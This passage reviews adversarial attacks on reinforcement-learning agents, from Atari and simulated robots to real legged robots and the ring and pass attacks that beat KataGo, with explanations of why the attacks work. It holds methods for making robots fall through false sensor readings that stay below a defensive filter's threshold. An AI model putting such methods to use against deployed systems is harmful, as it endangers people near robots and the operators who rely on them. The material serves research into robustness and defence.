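These experiments don't rule out the view that the weakness is specific to computer vision. The agents of Huang's team processed the screen with convolutional layers, and Lin's agents also worked from pixels, so the attacks may have fooled only the part of the network that works out what is on the screen. In the Pong example, moving the paddle towards a ball was a sensible decision, and the error was detecting a ball that wasn't there. The Atari results therefore count only against the classifier version, and only if that version says that acting over many steps gives protection.

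*Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) describes 620 physical trials of attacks on robots performing surgical subtasks. The attacks reduced the robots' success rate by an average of 61%. The result matters to anyone planning to use such robots, but the attacks worked through visual inputs, so it does not help distinguish a weakness in agents from a weakness in vision.

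The Atari experiments also let the attacker edit what the agent receives, which few real attackers can do. A pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car but cannot change selected pixels in its camera images.

### Robots that receive positions instead of pictures

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that neither uses images nor edits the target's inputs. The attacker controls one player in a two-player game and, like any player, can only move its own body. The paper uses "adversarial policy" to mean an opponent trained to make one fixed agent, the victim, fail.

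The victims were simulated robots that Bansal and colleagues had trained and released in 2018. Each received the positions and velocities of its own joints, the contact forces on them, and the positions of its opponent's joints. The policies for one game used fully connected layers and the others used LSTMs, so none was convolutional. The robots learned by self-play, playing against earlier versions of their opponents for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps. Self-play is close to adversarial training, because each player keeps searching for ways to beat the other. It should have made these victims harder to attack than an Atari agent that had never faced an opponent trying to confuse it.

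Fixing the victim turns a two-player game into a problem for one player. Let T give the next state of the game from the current state s and the actions of both players, a_α for the adversary and a_v for the victim. The adversary then faces an environment with the rule

T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_v), where a_v comes from the victim's policy

The attacker could not see the victim's weights, so it had no gradient to follow. But it could play against the victim as often as it liked, which is enough for reinforcement learning because the attacker can treat the victim's behaviour as part of the environment. Gleave and colleagues trained the attacker with PPO, a standard algorithm, giving it a positive reward at the end of a game for a win and a negative one for a loss or a draw. They call the attacker's access to the victim black-box, although a later paper with Gleave as co-author calls it grey-box.

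Training an adversary took 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train its victim, or about eight hours on four processor cores. These figures slightly understate the effort, because the team trained five adversaries per victim and picked the best, after a random search over 100 combinations of training settings. The five runs together still took only 100 million steps, at most 15% of the victim's own training.

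The adversary played the blocker, the goalkeeper or a wrestler in four games:

| Game | How the adversary can win | What it learned to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | The runner does not reach the finish line | Lie on the ground in a contorted position | Won 86% of games, against 47% for a normal opponent |
| Kick and Defend | The kicker does not score | Stay near the goal without ever standing up | Did better than normal opponents against most victims |
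| Sumo Humans | The victim falls first | Kneel in the middle of the ring | One victim fell in 88% of games, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% against two others, less than normal opponents did |
| Sumo Ants | The victim, a four-legged robot, falls first | No effective tactic | Did poorly |

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary lay on the floor and the runner fell over, even though the adversary never touched it. A human runner would go past someone lying on the floor, so the case meets the definition of an adversarial example. In Sumo Humans, the adversary loses if it falls, so it could not use this tactic, and its results were mixed.

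To check whether the victims fail against any opponent unlike the ones they trained with, the team tested them against two untrained opponents, one that moved at random and one that went limp. Each won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in the two sumo games, so an unfamiliar opponent was not enough to make the victims lose those games. In Kick and Defend, the untrained opponents won between 30% and 50%, so some of the adversary's success there may come from kickers that struggle to score against any unusual goalkeeper.

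### Blinding the victim to its opponent

An adversary lying on the ground could defeat a runner by physically getting in the way, or because its joint positions act as a harmful input to the runner's network. To find out which, Gleave and colleagues built a masked victim. It had the same weights as the ordinary victim but always received a fixed, typical starting position in place of the opponent's real one. Masking should protect the victim if the adversary won through the input, but should not help, and might well hurt, if the adversary won by obstruction.

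| Share of games the opponent won in You Shall Not Pass | Ordinary victim | Masked victim |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Masking hurt the runner against a normal opponent, as expected, because the runner could not tell where the blocker was. But it raised the runner's wins against the adversary from about one game in seven to 99 in 100. The adversary's body on the ground was therefore almost no physical obstacle, and the runner had been falling because of the numbers it received as a description of that body. The other games showed a similar trend, though less clearly.

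The test also rules out that the adversary is just a better player. A better player should beat a handicapped victim even more easily, yet the adversary lost to the victim that normal opponents beat most often. Players in these games can't be ranked on a single scale of skill. Gleave and colleagues therefore advised caution with self-play, which works best where beating a strong opponent means being strong in general. They also noted that extra information can never harm an ideal reasoner, who is free to ignore it. It did harm these networks when the adversary controlled it.

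The researchers also recorded the outputs, called activations, of 128 units in the victim's network at each time step. They fitted a statistical model to the activations that occurred against a normal opponent, then used it to estimate how likely the activations against other opponents were. The activations against the adversary were the least likely, and they varied more from one time step to the next than those against normal or random opponents.

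This agrees with the masking test, because the adversary pushes the victim's network into unusual states. But a randomly moving opponent produced activations only slightly more likely than the adversary's, and it almost never won in You Shall Not Pass. Unusual activations alone therefore don't make a victim lose. The adversary must be finding particular unusual states that lead to bad actions, which the analysis does not identify. The masking test is stronger evidence because it changed one thing and measured whether the victim won.

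These results count against the modality version because the harmful inputs were joint positions. They also count against an architecture version that blames convolution. An advocate of the classifier version could still point out that the robots reacted to each observation, with some memory in the LSTMs, and never planned ahead by searching through possible futures.

### How many numbers does the attacker need?

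Some researchers had argued that classifiers become easier to attack as their inputs get larger. Gleave and colleagues tested this idea in their sumo games. The humanoid wrestler has 24 joint-position values and the four-legged wrestler has 15, and the adversary was much less successful with the four-legged body. This is weak evidence because it compares only two bodies, which also differ in other ways. A four-legged robot, for instance, is presumably harder to topple.

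Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, varied the number of inputs in a game called Simple Push. One player knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the other has to work this out by watching the first. The attack failed in the original game. The researchers then let the players send each other messages that didn't affect the rules or rewards. A perfect player would ignore these messages, but each possible message adds a number to what the other player observes. The attack worked with 50 or more possible messages but not with fewer than 25. This is a cleaner test than comparing two bodies, because the added inputs could only confuse the victim.

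The linear calculation for images also predicts that more inputs help the attacker, but it can hardly explain this attack. With 24 inputs instead of 10,000, the shift of 10 in the earlier example shrinks to 0.024. The adversary succeeded because it could change each input greatly by folding its body into positions that no normal opponent takes. An attacker with few inputs apparently needs to be able to change each one more.

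An attacker who can directly alter an agent's observations can succeed even when those observations consist of only 17 numbers. This was the case for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025). A version whose training experience included no adversary performed well without noise but much worse under strong attacks on its observations.

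### Walking robots

The robots discussed so far were all simulated, some crudely. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked controllers for ANYmal, a real four-legged robot. Their first target was a deliberately simple controller that received 48 numbers describing the robot's body and its commands, and nothing about the terrain. In simulation, four standard tests with random pushes of up to 100 newtons never toppled the robot in 1,000 trials. An adversary that chose its pushes within the same limit toppled it every time. The gap resembles the one between random noise and chosen changes to an image, although a push acts on the robot's body rather than on the controller's inputs.

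People found the weakness hard to discover. One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to topple the simulated robot with a joystick, and three succeeded. Their average times ranged from 4 to 11.5 seconds. A trained adversary with a similar rate of action and a similarly limited view took 1.4 seconds.

The second target was a controller used in a winning entry to a US defence agency's competition for underground robots, where terrain and sensing are both poor. This time the attacker did manipulate inputs, adding errors of up to 3 degrees to the robot's estimate of its own orientation and issuing awkward walking commands of at most half a metre per second. The real robot lost its balance on a flat floor, and the researchers stopped each trial just before it hit the ground. The attack did not alter the controller's scan of the surrounding terrain. It needed both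 the false orientation and the commands to succeed, and orientation errors of up to 2 degrees were too small. The robot's natural errors already peaked at nearly 3 degrees on an ordinary indoor floor, so the attack used errors of about the size that can occur in normal operation but controlled the order in which they came.

Shi and colleagues also report one of the better results for defenders. They retrained the controller with the adversary present in 5% of its practice, after which newly trained adversaries could no longer topple it, even with errors of up to 5 degrees. It followed commands about as well as before. The same retraining helped the simple controller less. The first adversary had been allowed to push it to one side only, and a new adversary that could push both ways succeeded by pushing it to the other side. Retraining seems to work when the practice covers everything the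 attacker will be able to do.

Most work since then has also attacked a controller's measurements and then trained the controller on the attacks. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) and the closely related *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describe adversaries that learn which of a simulated four-legged robot's measurements to disturb. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained an adversary to disturb both the measurements and the motor commands of the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. As in Lin's Atari attack, the adversary is penalized for every step at which it interferes, so it interferes mainly when the robot is close to falling. The team argues that constant interference would only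 teach the robot to move timidly. They report that the retrained G1 crossed difficult ground more reliably.

*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes tests in which attacker and defender kept adapting to each other. A humanoid robot reached its goal in all eight undisturbed runs, but attacks disrupted 30 of 40 runs without a defence. One attack made the robot fall by feeding it false motion-sensor readings. A defensive filter that rejected large tilt readings did not stop these falls at first, and a later attack kept its false readings just below the filter's threshold. Even with a defender, the robot reached its goal in only 11 of 90 runs against attacks that had worked when it was undefended. Some of the attacks also injected motor commands, which is ordinary sabotage and does not test how the robot's policy responds to its inputs, so only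 the falls caused by false readings alone are relevant to adversarial examples.

The closest recent relative of Gleave's games is a contest between two four-legged robots, each trying to cross the other's line. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained policies for it on observations of 62 numbers. They first train a safety filter that overrides any action likely to end in a fall or a collision, and then train the policy to compete with the filter already in place. Their aim is low exploitability, which they define as

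exploitability = value of the game − payoff against the worst possible opponent

The value of the game is what a perfect player could guarantee. The filtered policy had the lowest exploitability of the nine methods compared, and it coped with a human opponent on real hardware. Nobody can test the worst possible opponent, so Wu and colleagues used the strongest of the policies they had trained for the comparison, and the true exploitability may be higher. Gleave and colleagues had used a harder test, training a new opponent against each finished victim. The guarantee that Wu and colleagues prove also assumes that the filters are perfect and that both players stick to safe moves. It therefore doesn't cover an adversary that wins by deliberately falling over, although in this game a robot that falls loses at once.

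### Were the victims just bad players?

An advocate of the capability version can answer most of this evidence. On this view, Gleave's victims lacked ordinary competence, however well they did against one another, because anyone who can run can pass a person lying on the floor. The adversary found a gap left by incomplete training. The victims had also met few kinds of opponent, because in self-play a policy practises against versions of one opponent that learned alongside it. None of those versions would have gained anything by lying down.

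If the runner in You Shall Not Pass loses because it trained against too few kinds of opponent, training it against the adversary should solve the problem. Gleave and colleagues tried this, and the adversary's win rate fell to about 10%, but the runner lost its skill against a normal blocker. A second version, trained against both, kept most of that skill, though the normal blocker won 57% of games, about nine points more than before. The team then trained new adversaries from scratch against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the original adversary had before the retraining. However, they won by lying where the runner would trip over them, which the original had not done. Tripping the runner is closer to a blocker's normal job, so the retraining may have removed the stranger weakness and left a more ordinary one.

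Czempin and Gleave tested the argument about opponents on a larger scale by training agents against whole populations. In Laser Tag, a shooting game on a grid, an adversary needed on average fewer than 15 million time steps to outplay a victim that had trained by self-play for 25 million. Against victims that had trained with 80 opponents, it needed almost twice as long. Each addition to the population helped less than the one before, the full defence took about 80 times the computation, and adversaries that kept training still eventually outplayed the victims. In Simple Push, training with two opponents made the victim much harder to beat, and adding more did not help further. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows. Variety in training therefore makes attacks harder, as the reply predicts, but it did not prevent them in Laser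 Tag, the richer of these two small games.

The argument about skill is harder to test with robots. Shi's team made ANYmal stumble on a flat floor even though its competition controller was capable, but a person walks better than ANYmal does. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, searched for weaknesses in one of the best available agents for a football video game. The search varied the starting situation, including the position of the ball, and kept the situations in which other policies would have done better. It found weaknesses in many parts of the pitch, some involving the offside rule. This extends the finding to a more capable agent, but one that people can still beat. Atari agents can play Pong better than people do, and Huang's and Lin's attacks worked on Pong, but only by altering pixels. A proper test of the argument needs a victim with more than human skill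 and an opponent that attacks it through legal moves alone. Go programs were the obvious candidates for the victim.

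## Did superhuman skill protect Go programs?

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. According to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay explaining later attacks on such programs, everyone then agreed that human dominance in Go was over. Open-source developers have since reproduced and extended DeepMind's work, and their best-known program is KataGo. If adversarial weakness disappears at or above human skill, as the capability version predicts, an opponent should find little to exploit in KataGo just by playing Go against it.

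In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether superhuman skill protects a Go program by training opponents against one. Several of them had worked on Gleave's attacks on simulated robots, and they wanted to know whether adversarial policies threaten all agents trained by self-play or only those that aren't skilled enough yet.

### How KataGo picks a move

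Two players, black and white, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. A group comes off the board when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the scoring that computers use, each player then counts their own stones and the empty points that only those stones surround. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second.

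KataGo's neural network takes in the board and gives two main outputs. The policy assigns a probability to every legal move, and the value is an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo can play from the policy alone, but it normally searches ahead, exploring a tree of possible continuations. Each step of the search, called a visit, follows one line of play from the current position until it reaches a new position, which the network then evaluates. To decide which line to follow, the program computes a score for every move c:

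score(c) = V(c) + α × π(c) × √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

Here V(c) is the average value of the positions already examined after move c, π(c) is the policy's probability for c, N is the number of visits to the current position, n(c) is the number of visits to c, and α is a constant.

Suppose that α is 1 and N is 101, so the square root is 10. Move A has an average value of 0.60, a policy probability of 0.5 and 49 visits, so it scores 0.60 + 0.5 × 10/50 = 0.70. Move B has a value of 0.55, a probability of 0.3 and 9 visits, so it scores 0.55 + 0.3 × 10/10 = 0.85. The search examines B next, although A has the higher average value so far. A third move with a provisional value of 0.5 and a policy probability of 0.001 scores 0.51 and stays unexamined. The search can correct the network's initial estimates, but it relies on the network's probabilities to choose which moves to examine. When the search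 ends, KataGo usually plays the move with the most visits.

KataGo learned by playing roughly 57 million games against itself. Training adjusted the network's policy to match the moves selected by the search and its value estimates to match the actual results, so the network gradually learned what the search had found. DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned the same way.

### Why Go looked like a hard case

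A Go player can only place a stone or pass, so an attacker can't make the tiny changes that are possible with an Atari agent's pixels. The robots were also easier to disrupt than a Go program, because a small error in balance can make a robot fall, whereas a Go program has to choose a clearly bad move to lose a won game.

Theory also gave reason for confidence. Go is zero-sum: one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games, idealised forms of self-play provably approach a Nash equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can exploit. KataGo's training isn't idealised, and Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can compute how far the program is from that equilibrium. Still, Wang and colleagues thought it plausible in advance that a professional-level program had come close. They also cite a 2020 argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that games like Go become more transitive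 as players improve. In a transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, so a poor player can't beat the champion.

KataGo also searches ahead, which none of the robots did. Anyone who still held the classifier version could reasonably hope that this search would catch the network's mistakes before KataGo played them.

The team estimated KataGo's strength on the Elo scale, where a player rated d points above an opponent is expected to win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of games. The best human player at the time was rated 3,845.

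| KataGo's visits per move | Estimated rating | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| No search | about 2,740 | A weak professional |
| 8 | about 3,060 | Among the top 500 in the world |
| 512 | about 4,500 | Well above the best player |

A lead of 655 points means winning about 98% of games. The estimates start from another program, ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and extend to other programs through matches between them. They assume that Go is transitive at high levels of play, which is fair for ordinary opponents, but the attacks would show that this fails for at least some unusual ones.

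There had been hints that such opponents existed. In a thread on the forum LessWrong, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a member of the team wrote that KataGo's main creator had told them of people who had already found ways to exploit AlphaZero-type programs.

### Training an opponent against one program

The attacker had grey-box access to KataGo's network, which stayed fixed while the attacker trained. This setting is realistic because anyone can download KataGo and practise against a copy.

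Wang and colleagues adapted KataGo's training procedure. In ordinary self-play, a program learns from the moves of both sides. The adversary instead played against the frozen victim and learned only from its own moves, because it was meant to exploit the victim, not imitate it.

The team also changed the search. KataGo's search models the opponent as playing like KataGo, so an adversary that used it unchanged would prepare for an opponent like itself. Instead, at every point in the tree where it was the victim's turn, the team drew a move from the victim's policy network. This predicts a victim that plays without search as well as any method can, but it underestimates one that searches. In a more exact version, the adversary ran the victim's full search at each of those points. With 600 visits for the adversary and 100 simulated visits for the victim each time, one move takes about 60,000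 extra visits. The team therefore used the faster version for training and for most of the tests.

The adversary's network was small and started from random weights. It used about a fiftieth as much compute per position as the victim's. It would have learned very little by losing every game to a much stronger opponent, so the team trained it against progressively stronger versions of KataGo. KataGo's developers have published the networks from its whole training history, and the adversary started against an early one. It moved on to a stronger network when it won more than half of its games. Once it reached the newest network, the team also let the victim search, and increased the number of visits in stages.

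The researchers looked for an adversary that beat KataGo but lost to players KataGo could beat, and they tracked how much compute its training used. A high win rate alone wouldn't have counted as success, because they might only have found a faster way to train a better Go player, which nobody would call an attack.

### An adversary that wins when KataGo passes

The first successful adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search. Training the adversary took as much computation as one V100 graphics processor does in about 20 days, or 0.13% of the computation used to train that network.

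*Pass attack*, on the project website made by FAR AI, one of the research organisations involved, describes how the adversary played. The adversary claimed one corner and let KataGo surround the rest of the board, where the adversary had scattered weak stones. KataGo could have captured most of these stones easily, but it passed. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. The adversary scored its corner, while KataGo scored nothing for the region that still contained enemy stones.

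In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its value estimate always gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning. It predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, when it was one move from losing by 86. The adversary's own network predicted the results almost perfectly, so a neural network can judge these positions.

People who knew Go were unimpressed by the attack. When two people finish a game, they agree on which stones are dead (beyond rescue) and remove them before counting. KataGo had won every published example by that custom. One experienced player in the *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* thread called the result an artefact of automatic scoring, and others suspected that the researchers had made KataGo play under rules it had not trained for.

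Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had been trained on the rules under which it lost and was configured to use them. KataGo trained on many sets of rules, with the current set given to the network as an input, and its creator estimated that the rules used in these games made up between a few per cent and 20% of its training. KataGo has optional features that make it pass sooner as a courtesy to human opponents, but the team had turned them off.

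The argument then came down to one exception in KataGo's training rules. KataGo did not need to capture enemy stones inside territory bordered by its own "pass-alive" groups, which are groups the opponent could not capture even with unlimited moves in a row. The groups around the disputed territory in the sample games weren't pass-alive, so the exception did not apply and KataGo would have lost those games in training too. After working through this, two of the objectors withdrew the claim that KataGo had been playing to different rules. The program's behaviour supports them, because with a little search it found that passing would lose and played on, whereas a program pursuing some other goal would have passed anyway.

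One participant in the thread made a better objection, arguing that the policy network only suggests moves for the search to check, so it doesn't matter if it misjudges a kind of position that hardly ever occurs, because a few search visits correct the mistake. The result is still real, but KataGo without search plays like a weak professional, so the pass attack could not test whether superhuman skill protects a program.

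The reported win rates against victims that did search also fell over time. The workshop version from late 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, claimed a win rate above 80% when KataGo searched enough to be "near-superhuman". According to a second-hand report in the LessWrong thread, KataGo's creator tried to reproduce the attack and found that even a tiny amount of search stopped it. He reportedly thought a bug in the program's code for playing matches against itself was a plausible cause. The results in the paper's final version show that the critics were close to right about search. The pass adversary won 87.8% of games against a victim with 8 visits, and only when it simulated the victim's search exactly. Its win rate fell to 8% at 16 visits, and from 32 visits on it could no longer exploit KataGo.

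The team then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when its remaining legal moves all lay inside its own secure territory. The pass adversary lost all 1,600 games against the patched version. The patch weakened ordinary play only slightly, as the patched program won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one without search and 461 with 2,048 visits. But it also created a new weakness. In some corners of the board, whichever player moves first loses their stones there, so it is best to pass. The patched KataGo had to move, and in one example this turned a win by 8.5 points into a loss by 25.5. One later adversary learned to set up such corners, but it lost to the unpatched KataGo.

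### An adversary that wins by surrounding a ring

Against the patched victim, the team trained a new adversary from random weights, and it found a quite different attack. The adversary built a small group, which KataGo surrounded with stones that joined into a ring. The adversary then surrounded the ring and slowly closed in. KataGo could still have saved the ring, often by capturing one of the groups around it, but it played elsewhere until it was too late. The adversary then captured the ring and won the game, often by more than 100 points.

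The adversary played poor opening moves in these games. In one game that the team analysed, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances had passed 90% before the tenth move, and a strong human in its position would have been just as far ahead. The estimate stayed above 99% for most of a typical game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

This adversary brought the word "superhuman" into the paper. In January 2023 Wang and colleagues put it in the title in place of "Professional-Level" and reported a win rate above 77%, measured against KataGo with 2,048 visits. With more training the adversary improved, and the abstract of the conference version, which Wang and colleagues published later in 2023, claims more than 97%. FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* gives the results of the fully trained adversary, which itself used 600 visits per move:

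| KataGo's visits per move | Games that the adversary won |
|---|---|
| No search (patched) | 100% |
| 4,096 (patched) | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 10,000,000 | 72% |

The adversary did slightly better in the unpatched rows, so it wasn't relying on the hole that the patch had opened.

At ten million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware. ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as much search when it beat the professionals. The 72% win rate that Wang and colleagues report comes from only 25 games, so the true rate could be from about 51% to 88%. Even 51% would be remarkably high against a program that should beat the best human nearly every time.

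Unfamiliarity alone does not explain these losses. The team also wrote simple opponents by hand. One played at random, one played along the edge of the board, and one mirrored KataGo's moves. Without search, the unpatched KataGo lost 45% of its games as black to the edge player, and an older network lost every game to both the edge player and the random one. The patched KataGo beat all of these opponents in almost every game. Random opponents had also failed against the robots in You Shall Not Pass.

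Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 2,220 days on one V100 GPU. This was 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, compared with 0.13% for the pass adversary. Most of it went into running the victim's deep searches, since the adversary played fewer than 2% as many games as KataGo had. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, already won 94% of games against the patched victim at 4,096 visits. An attacker with limited resources could not easily repeat this training from scratch, but copying a known strategy would be easier.

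### What searching ahead could and could not catch

More search did help KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where a correct move would still have won. KataGo ranked a winning move first in five of these positions with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000.

But the adversary adapted to deeper search. Pelrine also counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture of the ring. The average was 6.4 moves against victims with 1,600 visits and 8.4 against victims with ten million, where the adversary had trained on much deeper search. A trap that closes later is harder to find because the search has to follow a longer line among more alternatives. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, and it chose a losing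 move in all five.

KataGo clearly plans when it uses search, so its losses are evidence against the view that only classifiers have this weakness. Planning made the attack take more computation and sometimes defeated it, but it did not make KataGo safe at any amount of search practical for a player.

### A novice beats the program that beats KataGo

Tony Wang, the paper's first author, is a novice at Go, but FAR AI's *Human games* reports that he beat the adversary convincingly. According to the paper, he beat the ring-building adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the pass adversary by even larger margins. The team also put the ring-building adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and reached a rank of around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

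The adversary regularly loses to beginners, which is the best evidence that it exploits KataGo instead of outplaying it. Its 97.3% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points. KataGo's rating was about 4,500 with 512 visits and higher with 4,096, so by Elo alone the adversary should be rated above 5,100 and no human should be able to beat it. The results are non-transitive, as in rock, paper, scissors: a novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the novice.

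Gleave's masking experiment ruled out the possibility that the robot adversaries won by playing better, and the human games rule it out for Go. According to the team's analysis, a competent human would also easily see and avoid the ring trap that KataGo falls into.

The games against people were an imperfect test because the adversary's search still simulated KataGo instead of the human. An accurate model of its human opponents might have helped, but the team doubts it would have helped much, because the adversaries often failed even against older versions of KataGo. For instance, when the pass adversary was beating the newest network almost every time, it won only about 22% of its games against a network from earlier in KataGo's training.

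### Other Go programs, and a human attacker

Such poor transfer between versions of one program suggests a flaw specific to particular weights. The team therefore tested the ring-building adversary, without further training, against two other strong programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Both programs used tens of thousands of visits per move, and the adversary's search simulated KataGo rather than its actual opponent.

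A 17-kyu player should win none of 274 games against programs of that class, so thirteen wins are good evidence of a shared weakness, even though these rates are much lower than 97%. But we can't tell from these wins how often Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo would lose to an adversary trained against them.

Pelrine studied the adversary's games and learned to build the rings himself, without a computer's help during play. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, a setting at which even top professionals normally lose. He also won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by people outside the team. It was the strongest bot on its server at the time. He then gave it a head start of three, five and finally nine free stones, which is an enormous advantage between people, and won each time.

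Pelrine's wins show more clearly than the transfer rates what kind of flaw this is. The ring is a strategy that a person can understand, describe to others and adapt to an opponent, whereas a faint pattern computed for one image classifier can't be reproduced by hand. The strategy does not depend on the exact weights of one network, so the low transfer rates probably reflect how closely the adversary had fitted its play to KataGo, not how robust the other programs were.

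They also raise the question of whether KataGo still counts as superhuman. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that it doesn't, because strong human players can beat the strongest programs. That is a reasonable use of the word, but if "superhuman" means that no person can find a way to win, then superhuman programs have no exploitable flaws by definition, and the capability version no longer predicts anything. The version worth testing was a prediction about programs that are better than people at ordinary play, and it failed for KataGo, which is better by a wide margin.

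Timbers and colleagues (2022), working independently, used a method similar to the KataGo attack to train an opponent against a private copy of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that this opponent won 90% of games when the victim played without search and 65% when the victim used 800 visits. The victim's strength is uncertain because it had never played KataGo or a human. Wang's team estimated it using three reference points, and the results ranged from the level of the top 300 human players to slightly superhuman. Timbers's result by itself is therefore only weak evidence that superhuman programs are vulnerable. But the two programs share no code, so a simple programming error is unlikely to explain both weaknesses. Both programs were trained through self-play with a neural network and tree search, and Wang's team concluded that the weakness lies in that kind of training.

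Lan and colleagues, also in 2022, attacked KataGo by altering the history of recent moves that its network receives as part of its input. Adding two chosen moves to this history made KataGo play badly at up to 50 visits, even though the same program with 800 visits judged that the extra moves hardly changed who was winning. This attack is closer to the panda picture than the ring of captured stones is, because it makes a small change that leaves the meaning of the input nearly intact. Wang and colleagues objected that the altered history implies KataGo has just chosen a poor move, which would practically never happen, and that an attacker who could choose the opponent's moves could simply make it resign. This objection is strong if the question is whether KataGo is safe to play against. It matters less if the question is whether small changes can fool the network, as they did at up to 50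 visits.

These experiments don't show whether the architecture is to blame, because KataGo processes the board with convolutional layers, much as an image classifier processes a photograph. They also don't show how common the problem is among highly skilled programs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and they propose attacking strong programs in other games to find out.

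## Why did the Go programs fail, and could they be repaired?

After KataGo's losses, there was still one good argument that adversarial vulnerability was a local flaw. KataGo's network is convolutional, like most of the image classifiers that researchers had fooled, and it has to recognise a ring of stones by its shape on the board. Perhaps the Go attacks had only exploited a flaw already known in image networks.

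The list of vulnerable programs fitted this suspicion. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) names six strong programs that the ring attack works on: KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt. The last two are closed-source but probably follow the same design as the others. In the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a member of the attacking team cited a video of those two misjudging positions, not losing games, as evidence that they were vulnerable. The obvious candidates for a shared cause were the convolutional network and training by self-play.

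### Counting around a ring

David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed a mechanism in the same discussion. To judge whether a group is in danger of capture, a network has to estimate how many liberties (empty points next to the group) it has left. In a network like KataGo's, each convolutional layer lets a point receive information only from the points right around it, so information from the far end of a long group takes dozens of steps to arrive, and training adjusts each step separately.

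Wu suggested that the network learns to count a group's liberties by passing running totals along the connected stones. For example, three stones in a row on an empty part of the board have 3, 2 and 3 liberties of their own. The total starts at 3 on the left, rises to 5 at the middle stone and reaches the correct total of 8 at the right-hand stone. The method works for any group that branches like a tree, because every path through the group comes to an end.

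A running total of liberties passed from stone to stone around a ring never reaches an end. Suppose that 20 stones form the outline of a six-by-six square and have 4 liberties left. If the total moves clockwise one stone per step, it returns to its starting point after 20 steps with the correct count of 4. But it carries no record of where it began, so it continues around the ring and reaches 8 after 40 steps. If the enemy stones around the ring have 6 liberties, the ring is losing the race by 4 to 6 and needs help at once. A network that counted 8 would rate the ring as safe and play elsewhere, as KataGo did. These numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has extracted such a count from KataGo's network.

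Programmers make a similar mistake when they write a routine that walks through a set of linked points without keeping a list of those it has visited. The routine is shorter, uses less memory and still works on trees, but it fails on loops. Wu thought that training did little to favor the correct version. He estimated that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, one appears every few years. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, cause no trouble because they are common and a few layers are enough to take in the whole ring.

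Wu's best evidence came from editing positions that KataGo misjudged. Breaking the ring removed the error in many of them, even when the enemy group inside stayed just as enclosed. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties lay outside it or were shared with the group inside. The essay's author doubted that the counting theory fully explained the failure, since KataGo solves simpler problems that involve interior liberties. Wu replied that this supported his theory, because the program copes with interior liberties but fails when there is a large ring. He also ran Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent program, on test positions, and all three badly misjudged rings.

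Wu was over 70% confident that this was roughly what happens, or at least that convolution and scarce data together were the main reason. The edited positions are strong evidence that rings cause the error, but weak evidence that convolution does, because a network of another design might make the same mistake. Wu wrote that he had "no idea" whether a transformer would do better, and nobody he knew had tried one in Go.

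### Replacing the convolutional network

A transformer makes a good test because any part of the board can influence any other within a single layer, without information having to travel from neighbour to neighbour. Tseng's team replaced the convolutional layers of KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which processes the board as two-by-two patches. They trained it from scratch, using only games played by it or by smaller transformers in the same series. Earlier Go transformers had learned from the games of convolutional programs and people, so they could have picked up a convolutional network's misjudgements from those games.

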